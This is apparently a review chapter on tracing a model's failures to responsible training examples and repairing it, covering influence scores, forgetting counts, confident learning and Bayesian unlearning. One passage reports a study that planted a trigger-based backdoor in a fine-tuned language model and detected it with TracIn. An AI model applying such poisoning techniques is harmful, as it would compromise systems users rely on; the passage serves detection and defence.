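In the third experiment, Tanno and colleagues deliberately replaced 30% of the images in the same four classes with altered versions. To make these, they trained separate "victim" networks on clean data and attacked them with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the network's loss. They labelled each altered image with the victim network's prediction, so a 7 that still looked like a 7 to a person might be labelled 1.

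Most of the methods found the altered images more often than chance. Deleting all the altered images repaired many more of the held-out failures than deleting the randomly noisy ones. This is consistent with the labels, which were wrong for the altered images but not for the noisy ones. The experiment can't show how much of the harm came from the pixel changes, because the labels changed with them. Adding the altered images with their original labels would have isolated the effect of the pixel changes.

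A similar contrast appears in a much larger model. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions with written explanations. Some training examples were used to plant a backdoor by pairing a trigger in a certain context with a wrong recorded answer. Others had the same trigger in different contexts, with the right answer. Like the noisy digits, these looked suspicious but did no harm. After fine-tuning, the attack succeeded on 80.9% of the prompts meant to activate it.

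TracIn with the answer's raw score separated poisoned examples from harmless trigger examples almost perfectly. Poisoned examples made up 94.7% of the top 5% of its ranking, and it flagged only 0.1% of the harmless trigger examples. Ranking by resemblance flagged 21.2% of the harmless ones, twice as many as random selection. When Li and colleagues deleted TracIn's top 10% and retrained, the attack's success rate fell to about 5%, with little change in accuracy on clean questions. They report the same overall trend on Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

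Most methods did badly on this task, however. GradSim, TRAK and LESS (another gradient-based method) scored no higher than 0.221 on the area under the precision-recall curve, whatever quantity they tracked. TracIn scored 0.872 and random selection 0.105. TracIn may have scored higher because it uses earlier copies of the model, from before the model had fully learned the poisoned answers. An engineer who has only the finished model can't use these copies.

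The defects found also depend on which failure is traced. In another test, Li and colleagues gave some ScienceQA examples wrong answers and others mismatched explanations. When the score was based on the model's answer, the area under the precision-recall curve for finding the wrong answers was between 0.64 and 0.94. When it was based on the loss on the explanation, the area fell to between 0.11 and 0.13. For mismatched explanations, the explanation loss worked better: GradSim scored 0.596 with it and 0.242 with the answer margin. An engineer who collects only wrong answers should therefore not expect to find the bad explanations.

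### Judging a repair

Tanno and colleagues report accuracy separately for the failures and the remaining test images. Accuracy on the failures starts at 0%, because the model got those images wrong, and accuracy on the remaining images starts at 100%. Almost any change to the model will therefore raise the first and lower the second.

Suppose a classifier gets 400 of 10,000 test images wrong. A second classifier, trained on the same data from a different random start, also gets 400 wrong, but 100 of its errors fall on different images. Accuracy on the original failures has risen from 0% to 25%, and accuracy on the rest has slipped from 100% to 99%, even though nobody has repaired anything. A repaired model should therefore be compared with one that has had the same number of randomly chosen images removed and gone through the same fine-tuning. Tanno and colleagues include this control, and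 in the label-noise experiment every method beat it.

The input-noise results warrant more caution because the researchers deleted so much of the data, 1,000 of the 3,000 MNIST images and 20,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. For the reference model, they removed only the corrupted images, about 12% of the training data. Most methods outperformed that reference by a wide margin in the adversarial experiment, but with roughly three times as many deletions.

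Large deletions can also unbalance the classes. The six MNIST classes without noise had about 300 images each. In the extreme case, all 1,000 deleted images would come from those six classes, leaving about 133 in each, against 300 in each of the four noisy classes. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding figures are 1,667 and 5,000. A model trained on such data would predict the four classes that supplied the query failures more often, and would get more of those failures right for that reason alone.

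The paper gives no class breakdown of the deleted images, so the real imbalance may have been much smaller. Accuracy on the remaining test images was about the same as for the other methods, which is evidence against an extreme shift specific to EWC-influence. But the random-deletion control can't rule out class imbalance as the explanation, because it takes images from every class alike. A stricter control would randomly delete as many images from each class as EWC-influence did.

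### Nine 0s and one 4

A model can also fail on a group because the sample contains too few examples from it, even when every example is correct. For example, with a flat prior, noise of variance 1, and ten readings, of which nine are 0 and one is 4, the averaging model's estimate is 0.4.

If the failure is a reading of 4, learning from it moves the estimate to 8/11 (0.727). If it is a reading of 0, the estimate moves to 4/11 (0.364). EWC-influence compares the fit at these single estimates, which gives the following scores.

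| Failure | Each training 0 | The training 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A reading of 4 | +0.184 | −1.125 |
| A reading of 0 | −0.014 | +0.132 |

When the failure is a 4, every 0 counts as a responsible example, though all nine 0s are accurate readings. Because they are identical, the engineer can't tell which are surplus. When the failure is a 0, the 4 is responsible by the same rule, and deleting it would remove the only member of the smaller group.

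A responsibility score can show which group of training examples conflicts with the failures, but not whether that group is over-represented. That depends on how common each digit is in use, which the formula does not take into account. The same sample, with the same scores, would be badly skewed if 0s and 4s were equally common in use, but representative if nine readings in ten were 0s. The engineer therefore has to find out the proportions separately.

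The scores don't show how many examples to delete either. If the two groups are equally common in use, the right estimate is 2, and deleting eight of the 0s would give it. But all nine have positive scores, and deleting all nine would move the estimate to 4, which is ideal for the 4s and as bad as possible for the 0s. Rescoring after each deletion doesn't help, because the score of each remaining 0 keeps rising, from 0.184 when there are nine to 1.56 when there is one. The engineer could tell when to stop only by checking the estimate against test readings of 0. Counting the 4 nine times would also bring the estimate to 2, without discarding eight accurate readings.

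Adding up the scores of single examples greatly underestimates the effect of deleting a group here. Eight 0s have a total score of 1.48, but deleting them raises the log-probability of a reading of 4 by 4.48. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes adding up single scores as a known source of error for groups. This error matters most for selection bias, where no single example contributes much and the harm comes from having many of them.

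### Group imbalance in real data

Tanno and colleagues name selection bias, along with wrong labels and outliers, as a source of failures, but they did not run an experiment that changed only the proportions of groups. Their evidence comes from the random-noise test, where the highest-scoring images came from the classes without noise. They point out that the noise had left fewer clean images in the other four classes. On MNIST, each noisy class had about 210 clean images, against 300 in each of the others. On this reading, the method had detected an imbalance, and deleting images from the noise-free classes would correct it.

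A simpler explanation is that all the query failures belonged to the four noisy classes, so the update pushed the model towards those four labels. Images with other labels would tend to lose probability even if all ten classes were the same size. Scoring the original, undamaged images against failures from the same four classes could test this. If images from the other six classes still ranked highest, class imbalance would not be the reason.

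*Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (2024) tests group imbalance directly, using a different attribution method. A datamodel predicts a network's output on a given input based on which examples were in its training set. D3M uses these predictions to find and remove the training examples that most reduce accuracy on the group where the model does worst. On CelebA-Age, a benchmark of celebrity photographs, this improved results for that group more than balancing the groups did, even though balancing removed 2.4 times as many examples.

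If the photographs in the larger groups were interchangeable, like the nine 0s, choosing which ones to delete could not have worked better than deleting the same number at random. Some must have done much more harm than others, and the paper reports that a small number of examples often causes most of the worst group's errors. Real group imbalance therefore seems to combine a surplus of ordinary examples with a few that conflict strongly with the smaller group. A responsibility score is better suited to finding those few than to correcting the surplus.

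D3M also has a version that needs no group labels, which would suit an engineer who doesn't know what a set of failures have in common. But the paper does not test EWC-influence, and datamodels normally require many training runs or an approximation of them.

Changing the proportions of groups in the training data doesn't always help the smaller group. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) finds that a group's share of the data has a strong effect on the model's performance on that group in some cases and almost none in others. The paper argues that the difference depends on how far apart the groups lie in the model's internal representation. Before deleting correct examples from a large group, an engineer could retrain without a random tenth of that group and check whether failures in the smaller group change more than they do between repeated runs on the full data.

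## Examples that stand out whatever the failure

Every score so far requires a set of failures. An engineer cleaning a dataset before deployment has none, but several methods can rank training examples without them. Some estimate how much removing an example would change the model, while others look for examples that the model fits badly or that are hard to learn. Their lists often include responsible examples, but also many unrelated to the misread 7s.

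### Deletion as subtraction

Nickl, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *The Memory Perturbation Equation*, estimate how a model changes when it loses some of its training data. They start with conjugate exponential-family models, in which the prior, the likelihoods and the posterior are all proportional to exp(⟨λ, T(θ)⟩). T(θ) is a fixed list of functions of the parameters, and λ, the natural parameter, holds their coefficients. Multiplying two such functions adds their natural parameters, so dividing by a likelihood subtracts one. For a deleted set M,

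λ(D∖M) = λ(D) − Σ over j in M of λⱼ

For the averaging model, we only need to track the precision and the precision times the mean. With a flat prior and readings {0, 0, 0, 4}, both equal 4. The reading of 4 contributed 1 to the precision and 4 to the product. Subtracting these contributions leaves 3 and 0, the same values we would get from the three 0s alone.

A neural network's posterior has no such λ, so Nickl and colleagues treat each training step as a Bayesian update of a simpler, conjugate approximation. An example's contribution is then minus its natural gradient, g̃ⱼ. This is the gradient of the example's average loss with respect to λ, multiplied by the inverse Fisher information of the approximate posterior. Adding the natural gradients of the deleted examples gives the Memory-Perturbation Equation:

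λ̂(D∖M) − λ(D) = ρ Σ over j in M of g̃ⱼ

Here ρ is the learning rate, often set to 1. The result is an estimate because it ignores how the deletion would change the contributions of the remaining examples. It is exact for conjugate models, whose contributions are fixed. With a Gaussian posterior centred on the trained weights, it leads to the influence function.

Nickl and colleagues point out that Tanno and colleagues' measures are not exact for conjugate models. This was true of the averaging model, whose first-order scores differed from the exact ones.

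### Error times variance

The equation also shows why a model depends heavily on some examples. Take a classifier with two classes. Let fᵢ be the log-odds it gives to the recorded label of training example i, and pᵢ the corresponding probability. The gradient of the example's loss is

∇ℓᵢ = (pᵢ − 1) ∇fᵢ

Deleting the example moves the trained weights by about H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. To see how this affects the log-odds, multiply by ∇fᵢ:

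change in fᵢ ≈ (∇fᵢᵀ H⁻¹ ∇fᵢ) (pᵢ − 1) = vᵢ eᵢ

The prediction error, eᵢ, is the gap between the model's probability and the recorded label. The prediction variance, vᵢ, is the variance of fᵢ under a Gaussian posterior with covariance H⁻¹, treating fᵢ as linear in the weights. It is high when the other training data only weakly constrain the output.

In the averaging model, the 4 has an error of 1 − 4 = −3 and a variance of 0.25, so the formula predicts that deleting it lowers the estimate by 0.75. The true drop is 1. For linear regression, the formula is exact if it uses the variance from the model without the example. Here that variance is 1/3, which gives the correct drop of 1.

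The table applies the formula to four invented images. The last column gives the approximate change in probability, which is the change in log-odds times p(1 − p).

| Training image | p | Error | Variance | Change in log-odds | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 7, labelled 7 | 0.98 | −0.02 | 0.05 | −0.001 | −0.00002 |
| Ordinary 7, labelled 1 | 0.02 | −0.98 | 0.05 | −0.049 | −0.001 |
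| Oddly drawn 7, labelled 7 | 0.95 | −0.05 | 1 | −0.050 | −0.002 |
| Oddly drawn 7, labelled 1 | 0.30 | −0.70 | 1 | −0.700 | −0.147 |

The model's prediction for the ordinary 7 labelled 1 is far from the label, but hundreds of similar 7s keep that prediction stable, so deleting the image changes little. The oddly drawn 7 with the right label has few similar images to support it, but deleting it also changes little because the model already fits it and its gradient is small. The product of error and variance is almost the same for both images, so an engineer who sees only the product can't tell a wrong label from a rare but correct image. Looking at the error and the variance separately would distinguish them.

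The oddly drawn 7 labelled 1 has a high error and a high variance, and the model's answer for that shape depends heavily on this image. Such an image is worth inspecting, though a correctly labelled but ambiguous digit could have the same values.

Memorisation can hide a wrong label here too. In linear regression with noise of variance 1, deleting example i changes the model's error on it from eᵢ to eᵢ/(1 − vᵢ), where vᵢ is the example's variance. An example with a variance of 0.95 and a training error of only 0.1 would therefore have an error of 2 after deletion.

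### From one example to another

By the same derivation, deleting a training example z changes f_F, the log-odds of a failure's correct label, by about c(F,z) e_z, where c(F,z) is the posterior covariance between f_F and f_z. The formula still includes e_z, the error of z, but the covariance replaces the variance of f_z. The covariance can be close to zero or have either sign, so an example the model depends on heavily may be irrelevant to the failures or even push the model toward their correct labels.

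A general detector can still limit the search. The size of a covariance is at most the square root of the product of the two variances, so, within this approximation, the effect of z on any failure is at most √v_F × √v_z |e_z|. The factor √v_z |e_z| is 0.22 for the ordinary 7 labelled 1, but only 0.05 for the oddly drawn 7 with the right label. The limit is over four times higher for the mislabelled image, even though deleting either image has about the same effect on its own log-odds. An engineer who wants a shortlist before seeing any failures should probably rank by √v|e| instead of v|e|.

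### Testing the estimates

Nickl and colleagues tested their estimates by deleting images and retraining. They sampled 1,000 training images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and 100 from CIFAR-10. For each image, they continued training from the existing weights without that image, then measured how much the model's probabilities for it had changed. They compared this change with their estimate, p(1 − p)ve, which they computed using a layer-by-layer approximation of H.

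The estimates correlated well with the true changes and roughly preserved their order. Most images had very little effect. A small fraction accounted for most of the large changes, and some of those images looked mislabelled or ambiguous. The CIFAR-10 evidence is weak, because if 1% of the images have large effects, a random sample of 100 will contain about one of them. The test also measured each deletion's effect only on the deleted image, so it gives no direct evidence about failures on other images.

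Estimates for deleting groups of images also correlated well with the results of retraining. The groups contained 16 images in a task with handwritten 3s and 5s, and 64 images on MNIST. On the smaller task, ignoring the covariances between the deleted images made little difference.

In a larger test, Nickl and colleagues removed each of the ten Fashion-MNIST classes in turn, continued training from the existing weights, and measured the loss on the test set. For two networks, this loss correlated well with an estimate computed from the removed class's training images. Shirts and pullovers were the most sensitive classes, and bags and trousers the least. The result on MNIST was similar.

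This is weaker evidence about deleting large groups than it appears. To save computation, the estimate replaces the summed gradient of the class with the gradient of one image at a time, so it mostly reflects the sensitivity of individual images. Shirts resemble several other kinds of clothing, and ranking the classes by difficulty might have given much the same order. The shirts' high sensitivity also doesn't mean that anything is wrong with them.

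The quality of the variance estimate also matters. Nickl and colleagues used ve to estimate the loss on each training image if the model had not seen it, and compared the total with the test loss during training. For networks trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, a diagonal approximation of the curvature gave poor results, and the layer-by-layer version did better. An optimiser that maintains its own variance estimates gave the best results, although they chose its starting value partly because it predicted the test loss well. The diagonal matrix in EWC-influence may have a similar weakness.

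### Counting how often the network forgets

An older detector needs no estimate of the posterior. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting During Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) recorded whether the network's classification was right or wrong each time an image came up in training. A forgetting event occurs when the network gets an image right one time and wrong the next. When ranking the images, they treated those the network never learned as forgotten infinitely often.

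On CIFAR-10, 31.3% of the training images had no forgetting events in any of five runs, compared with 91.7% on MNIST. The number of forgetting events per image was fairly consistent between runs from different random starts, with an average correlation of 0.89.

When Toneva and colleagues changed 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random, the most forgotten images had wrong labels, and every image with a wrong label was forgotten at least once or never learned. But in the original data, unusual images with correct labels were also forgotten often. When they instead added very strong noise to the pixels of 20% of the images and kept the labels, the forgetting counts resembled those for wrong labels. A high count therefore doesn't show whether an image has a wrong label, poor quality or an uncommon subject. Noisy images may also be harmless, as Tanno and colleagues found with milder corruption.

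Deleting the images a model forgets most often can also make it worse. Toneva and colleagues removed the 30% of CIFAR-10 images with the fewest forgetting events, and test accuracy stayed about the same. When they removed blocks of 5,000 images, accuracy generally fell further for blocks with more forgetting events. The trend reversed only for the blocks with the most forgetting events, where they suggest that some images were outliers or had wrong labels. The network evidently learned something useful from most of the frequently forgotten images.

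Nickl and colleagues later classed forgetting counts as a heuristic measure that is not derived directly from deleting data. The counts track the error more closely than they track the variance. In the original experiments, images with more forgetting events also tended to be misclassified by a wider margin. The rank correlation between the count and the margin, which is negative for misclassified images, was −0.74. An engineer with only the finished model would also have to train again to collect the counts.

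### Confident learning

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, deal specifically with wrong labels. They divide the training data into four parts and predict the labels in each part with a model trained on the other three. Each model has not seen the images whose labels it predicts, so memorisation can't hide a wrong label.

The method then sets a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability of that class among images with its label. Suppose images labelled 7 get an average probability of 0.90 for "7", and images labelled 1 get an average of 0.80 for "1". An image labelled 1 with a probability of 0.93 for "7" exceeds the threshold for 7, so the method flags the label as a likely error. An ambiguous image with probabilities of 0.60 for "7" and 0.40 for "1" exceeds neither threshold, so the method does not flag it. If an image exceeds several thresholds,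 the method takes the most probable of those classes as the likely true label.

Of the four kinds of image in the table above, confident learning is best at finding the ordinary 7 labelled 1. It is less likely to flag images that are merely noisy or unusual, because the model's predictions for them are often spread over several classes.

Northcutt and colleagues assume that the chance of a labelling mistake depends only on the true class, not on the individual image. This is a reasonable approximation if a faulty script swaps 1s and 7s, but human annotators probably make more mistakes on badly written 7s, which are also the images the model is least confident about.

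With 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, the method's default version found 86% to 88% of the errors, and 67% to 70% of the images it flagged had wrong labels. At the lower end of both ranges, it would find 8,600 of the 10,000 wrong labels and also flag about 4,200 correct ones. Deleting the flagged images and retraining still raised test accuracy from about 78% to 91%.

The results are less clear when nobody has planted the errors. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Northcutt and colleagues checked 500 flagged images by hand and found a real problem with 58% of them. That figure includes photographs that show several objects or belong to classes with overlapping definitions, so the share with plainly wrong labels was lower. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that the errors confident learning found in CIFAR-10 did not match those that people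 recognised. The thresholds may explain part of the mismatch, because they tend to exclude the ambiguous images on which people disagree.

### When a failure set adds information

A general detector is usually enough to reduce the number of wrong labels in a dataset. Confident learning took less than three hours on CIFAR-10, including the final retraining, and doesn't need a record of the model's failures. It would have been a natural comparison for Tanno and colleagues' label experiment, because they swapped labels between classes at fixed rates, as confident learning assumes. Without that comparison, their results don't show that an engineer needs the failures to find wrong labels of this kind.

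The failures matter much more when the responsible examples look normal. The earlier sample had nine 0s and one 4, with an estimate of 0.4. Deleting the 4 changes the estimate by −0.36 according to the error-times-variance formula, while deleting a 0 changes it by +0.04, so any detector based on this measure ranks the 4 first. But if the failures are readings of 4, the 0s are responsible, as the earlier scores showed, and deleting the 4 would make the failures worse.

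A failure set can also help prioritize a long list of suspected label errors. If confident learning flags 12,800 images and the engineer has time to check 500, it makes sense to check the 500 with the highest responsibility scores for the failures. High-scoring images that confident learning did not flag may well have correct labels, and could indicate a selection-biased sample instead.

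## Removing the responsible examples

Deleting the examples with high responsibility scores tests the diagnosis and, if the diagnosis is right, repairs the model. Tanno and colleagues point out that a network retrained from scratch on the remaining data may differ greatly from the deployed one and lose other useful properties. They therefore adjust the existing model, using the rule that dividing the posterior by the likelihood of C gives the posterior without C.

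### Three ways to delete an example

The simplest method is to fine-tune on the remaining data, continuing to train from θ̂ without C. This may change the weights too little if the network has memorised its training data. The remaining examples then have almost no loss, so their gradients are close to zero and barely move the weights away from values that also fit the wrong labels.

The second method takes one step away from the deleted examples:

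θ̂₋ = θ̂ − γ J⁻¹ ∇log p(C|θ̂)

This is the linear influence update with the sign reversed and C in place of F. It adapts the Newton step that *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) uses to delete data.

The third method, EWC-deletion, is Tanno and colleagues' own. With the prior term set to zero, as in their experiments, it maximises

−log p(C|θ) − (N/2) (θ − θ̂)ᵀ J (θ − θ̂)

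This is the EWC objective for learning from C with the sign of the first term reversed.

In the averaging model with readings {0, 0, 0, 4}, deleting the 4 should move the estimate from 1 to 0. For EWC-deletion, setting the slope of the objective to zero gives (θ − 4) − 4(θ − 1) = 0, so θ = 0. The single step, with γ = 1/N, gives 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. With repeated steps, the estimate would approach the EWC answer, as in the update on the failures.

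Tanno and colleagues' formula is off by 0.25 because it uses the curvature of all four readings. Guo and colleagues use the curvature of the remaining three, which gives the exact answer, 1 − 3/3 = 0.

The choice of Fisher matrix also matters. The empirical Fisher is 3 instead of 1, which makes the penalty three times too strong. Most of the excess comes from the reading the engineer wants to delete.

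| Method | Estimate after deleting the 4 |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the remaining data, to convergence | 0 |
| Newton step, curvature of the remaining data | 0 |
| Single step, curvature of all the data | 0.25 |
| EWC-deletion, true Fisher value | 0 |
| EWC-deletion, empirical Fisher value | 0.73 |

Guo and colleagues developed their Newton step for privacy. When someone asks a company to erase their data, nobody should be able to tell from the resulting model that the data was ever there. If a weight in a linear model is non-zero only when a particular example was in the training data, shrinking that weight almost to zero still reveals that the example was used. They therefore add a random term to the training loss to hide any error that the Newton step leaves. An engineer repairing a classifier doesn't need this protection, because such a small trace of an example would hardly affect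 the predictions.

Their guarantees cover linear models with a regularised convex loss, so they don't extend to a deep network trained end to end. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) finds that one Newton step can be too few when the model has many parameters relative to the amount of data. Good predictions then require at least two steps, even after deleting one example. This supports the general idea of running the update for longer, as EWC-deletion does, though it keeps the same approximate curvature throughout.

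### Why EWC-deletion can run away

The gradient on a classifier's weights grows as the classifier deletes an example, whereas it shrinks as the classifier learns one. It is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the recorded label. For a memorised 7 labelled 1 with p = 0.99, this factor starts at 0.01 and approaches 1 as p falls, and the gradient always acts to lower p. A network that had never seen the image might give the label "1" a probability of 0.05, but the deletion term, −log p(C|θ), has no upper bound and keeps rising as the probability falls to 0.001 or to one in a billion.

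The exact log posterior includes log p(C|θ), so adding −log p(C|θ) cancels that term and leaves the log posterior for the remaining data. But EWC replaces the log posterior with a quadratic that matches it only near θ̂, so the terms no longer cancel farther away.

Even in the averaging model, the estimate can diverge if J is too small. With J = 0.2 instead of 1, the penalty is weaker than the deletion term at large distances, and an optimiser starting at 1 would push the estimate towards minus infinity.

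For a deep network, the problem remains even with the right J. In a ReLU network with L layers and no biases, multiplying every weight by s multiplies the output scores by s to the power L. The deletion term can grow at that rate, while the penalty grows only as s², so with three or more layers the objective has no overall maximum. The MNIST classifier in the experiments has five layers with weights. EWC-deletion can give a sensible result for such a network only if the optimiser settles at a local maximum near θ̂ or stops in time.

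Rawat, Requeima and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges and Pitfalls of Bayesian Unlearning*, tested a method of the same form as EWC-deletion. They trained a network with 50 hidden units on 300 noisy points from a sine wave, deleted the middle 200, and compared the result with a network trained only on the other 100. A large penalty weight kept the model close to the original, while a very small one made the deleted points extremely improbable.

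Rawat and colleagues also found that the division can fail. In the averaging model, deleting the 4 lowers the posterior's precision from 4 to 3. If a poor approximation had put that precision at 0.8, subtracting 1 would give −0.2, and a probability distribution can't have a negative precision.

They also suggest, but did not test, the alternative of making the model's predictions on deleted data as uncertain as possible. This might suit an image unlike anything else in the training set, but it works less well for a mislabelled 7, which a repaired classifier should confidently recognise as a 7.

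### Deleting from a distribution

*Variational Bayesian Unlearning* deletes from a distribution over the parameters instead of a single setting. It looks for the distribution q that minimises

E[log p(C|θ)] under q + KL(q ‖ p(θ|D))

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far one distribution is from another. The first term favours parameter settings that fit C badly, and the second keeps q close to the original posterior. The sum also equals

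log p(C|D∖C) + KL(q ‖ p(θ|D∖C))

A divergence is never negative, so the objective is at least log p(C|D∖C), and it reaches that value only when q is the posterior without C. If q must come from a simpler family, such as the Gaussians, the minimizing q is what *Coherent Information Deletion* calls a projection of the retrained posterior onto that family.

This lower bound requires the exact posterior. With an approximation, the greatest errors tend to be at parameter settings to which the approximation assigns very low probability. *Variational Bayesian Unlearning* offers two remedies. One ignores the deleted data at any setting where the approximate posterior's density is below a chosen fraction of its peak. The other reverses the divergence, so that the optimiser uses settings drawn from the original approximate posterior, which rarely include the improbable ones.

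In a test with two classes, blue and yellow, most of the deleted points were yellow. Without either remedy, the model became confident that the region around the deleted points was blue, and its predictions were much further from a retrained model's than before the deletion. A threshold of one billionth of the peak gave reasonable results, and the reversed divergence worked without a threshold.

The difference between the two objectives was also large in a regression on about two million flights, from which the researchers deleted 100,000. Before deletion, the divergence from the retrained posterior was 4,344. With no threshold, the original objective reduced it to 2,630 and the reversed one reduced it to 455.

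The evidence on neural networks is weaker. For a Fashion-MNIST classifier, the researchers treated only the 650 weights of the last layer as uncertain and deleted a random 10,000 of the 60,000 images. The reversed method's predictions matched those of the retrained model on 99.34% of the test images and those of the original model on 99.22%, a difference of 12 images in 10,000. Deleting random images hardly changed the predictions, so this result is weak evidence about repair, where the engineer deletes images because they are expected to change the predictions.

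### Deleting the top 15%

Tanno and colleagues compared the three deletion methods on the datasets with swapped labels. They ranked the training images by EWC-influence and deleted the top 15% (450 images on MNIST and 7,500 on CIFAR-10). They ran EWC-deletion and the single step at several strengths, because a stronger deletion may fix more failures but also spoil more correct predictions. They used fine-tuning on the remaining data as a reference for the best result deletion could achieve.

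On MNIST, EWC-deletion gave a considerably better trade-off than the single step and came much closer to fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, its best accuracy on the failures was 5% higher, while its best accuracy on the other test images was less than 1% lower.

The CIFAR-10 result doesn't show which method is better overall. Each method's best accuracy on the failures may come from a different strength setting than its best accuracy on the rest. The two groups also differ in size. If a classifier had 1,000 held-out failures and 8,000 correct predictions, a 5% gain on the failures would correct 50 predictions, while a 1% loss on the rest would make 80 wrong. EWC-deletion would still be preferable if the failures mattered much more than other mistakes.

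In these experiments, Tanno and colleagues scaled the penalty so that the factor N/2, about 1,500 on MNIST, became a number between 20 and 100. If that scaling is taken literally, the penalty was 15 to 75 times weaker than the derivation requires. But if their code averaged the loss over the 450 deleted images instead of summing it, the penalty was 6 to 30 times stronger than required. In either case the strength did not come from the derivation, so an engineer would have to tune it.

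Tanno and colleagues used accuracy on query failures to decide when to stop both EWC-deletion and the single-step method, so these failures also influenced the repair, although they say they used them only to identify causes. For EWC-deletion, they set aside 10% of the query failures to choose the stopping point, or about 40 images on MNIST. Choosing a stopping point can't teach a network much about individual images, and the held-out failures remain a fair test of the repaired model.

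However, early stopping makes the experiment a weaker test of the diagnosis. The optimiser stops when the model performs best on the failure cases, which may be well before or after the model resembles one trained without C. For a stricter test, the engineer could fine-tune on the remaining data and choose the stopping point using ordinary validation images.

Fine-tuning is probably the better choice for the repair too. It requires no extra data, because the engineer already needed the whole training set to compute the responsibility scores. Much of the research on deletion, including that of Rawat and colleagues, instead assumes that the remaining data is no longer available. EWC-deletion should be quicker per pass, since it processes only the deleted 15%, but the published timings cover the search for responsible examples, not the repair.

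### Training on the failures instead

The engineer already has the failures with their correct labels and could train on them instead. Tanno and colleagues tried this in a preliminary experiment, penalizing the squared distance from the original weights. The resulting model got more of the held-out failures right than the one fine-tuned on the remaining data, but its accuracy on the other test images was 6% lower on MNIST and 21% lower on CIFAR-10.

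The MNIST classifier originally had about 800 failures, half of them held out, and about 9,200 correct predictions. Losing 6% of those correct predictions adds about 550 errors, which is more than the roughly 400 held-out failures. Training on the other failures therefore made the classifier worse overall on images not used in that training.

The comparison may exaggerate the harm, because its penalty treated every weight equally and EWC was designed to improve on such penalties. The engineer already has a model trained on the failures with an EWC penalty, the failure-updated model that produced the scores. Tanno and colleagues don't report that model's accuracy, which would have shown whether the deletion step was necessary.

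The averaging model shows why deletion can still help when there are few failures. Deleting the 4 brings the estimate to 0 at once. If the 4 remains in the data, it still raises the estimate, so the model would need to learn from 36 failures at 0 to bring the estimate down to 0.1.

Deletion can also be combined with training on the failures. In the same experiment, fine-tuning on the remaining data and the query failures gave the best trade-off between performance on the held-out failures and on the other test images. Some of this gain may come from having more data, since the query failures add about 400 difficult, correctly labelled images to an MNIST training set of 3,000. Adding 400 new images chosen at random instead would show how much of the gain depends on using failures.

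### What deletion throws away

Another objection, from Huang and colleagues, is that the examples a method identifies as harmful may also contain good information, so erasing them can harm the model.

Suppose the 4 in the averaging model should have been 0, but the instrument added 4 by mistake. Deleting the reading gives the right estimate, 0, with a variance of 1/3. Correcting the reading to 0 gives the same estimate with a variance of 1/4, because the model keeps all four readings.

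Deleting good readings by mistake does more harm. If the engineer deletes the 4 and two of the 0s, only one reading is left and the estimate has a variance of 1. The engineer can't detect this harm from the estimate alone, because it is still 0.

Both losses can occur with images. A mislabelled 7 still shows what a 7 can look like. If 300 of the 450 deleted MNIST images were mislabelled, deletion would discard 300 usable images of digits along with 150 correctly labelled ones. Some of those 150 may be rare shapes that the classifier could not learn from other images.

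Huang and colleagues therefore realign the inputs and labels of suspect examples to recover what is useful in them. Their method relies on a clean dataset. An engineer without one could have the suspect images checked and their labels corrected by hand. At five seconds each, 450 digits would take less than 40 minutes, while 7,500 photographs would take more than ten hours. For a small dataset, this is probably better than any of the deletion methods, since it also keeps the correctly labelled images.

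Correction can also fail, because it cannot restore an image that noise has made unreadable, and a selection-biased sample may contain no errors to correct.

### Repairing the weights without the training data

Some methods repair a network without tracing its failures to the training data. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis and Property Refinement* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents one such method, ProRepair. It starts from individual failures, or from a rule that the network should obey over a range of inputs. In one example, the rule is that a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft should report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is distant and slow.

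ProRepair keeps the later layers of the network fixed and computes a box of internal feature values for which they give the right answer. It then changes the early layers so that the failing inputs produce features inside the box. A verification program checks whether the network now satisfies the rule for every input in the range. Where the check fails, ProRepair divides the range into smaller parts and repairs the network on each.

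Ma and colleagues report that ProRepair fixed all 36 networks that violated safety rules, while the best earlier method fixed 8. It repaired individual failures 5 to 2,000 times faster than earlier methods with similar guarantees. Both comparisons were with other methods of direct repair, so they don't show how ProRepair compares with deleting training examples.

The guarantee is valuable when a rule must hold without exception, because deleting training examples cannot ensure that it will. ProRepair also works when the training data is unavailable or is unrelated to the failure. But if mislabelled 7s caused the failures, those examples remain in the training set, and the next network the engineer trains on it may misread 7s again.

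## How stable the attributions are, and how far they scale

If the engineer retrained the network on the same 3,000 digits from a new random start, different images might rank highest. The ranking could also be wrong because the method approximates the posterior poorly. And the estimated effect of deleting an image from the finished network may differ from the actual effect of training without that image from the beginning.

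### Training the same network again

In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) measured how much randomness in training affects attributions. They treat repeated training runs as draws from the posterior, so a training image's effect on a test image has a mean and a variance. They trained a small convolutional network on 150 MNIST images and on 500 CIFAR-10 images, ten times with each training image and ten times without it, and kept the last five checkpoints of each run. For every pair of training and test images, they used a t-test to check whether the effect was distinguishable from noise. The table gives the average p-values, which are high when noise dominates.

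| Dataset | What varied between runs | Actual retraining | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Starting weights | 0.331 | 0.352 |
| MNIST | Order of the training batches | 0.025 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Starting weights | 0.692 | 0.575 |
| CIFAR-10 | Order of the training batches | 0.487 | 0.484 |

The researchers often could not distinguish the effect of a single training image from noise, even when they measured it by retraining. This was harder with larger models. On MNIST, when only the batches varied, the average p-value for retraining rose from 0.025 for the small network to 0.786 for a vision transformer.

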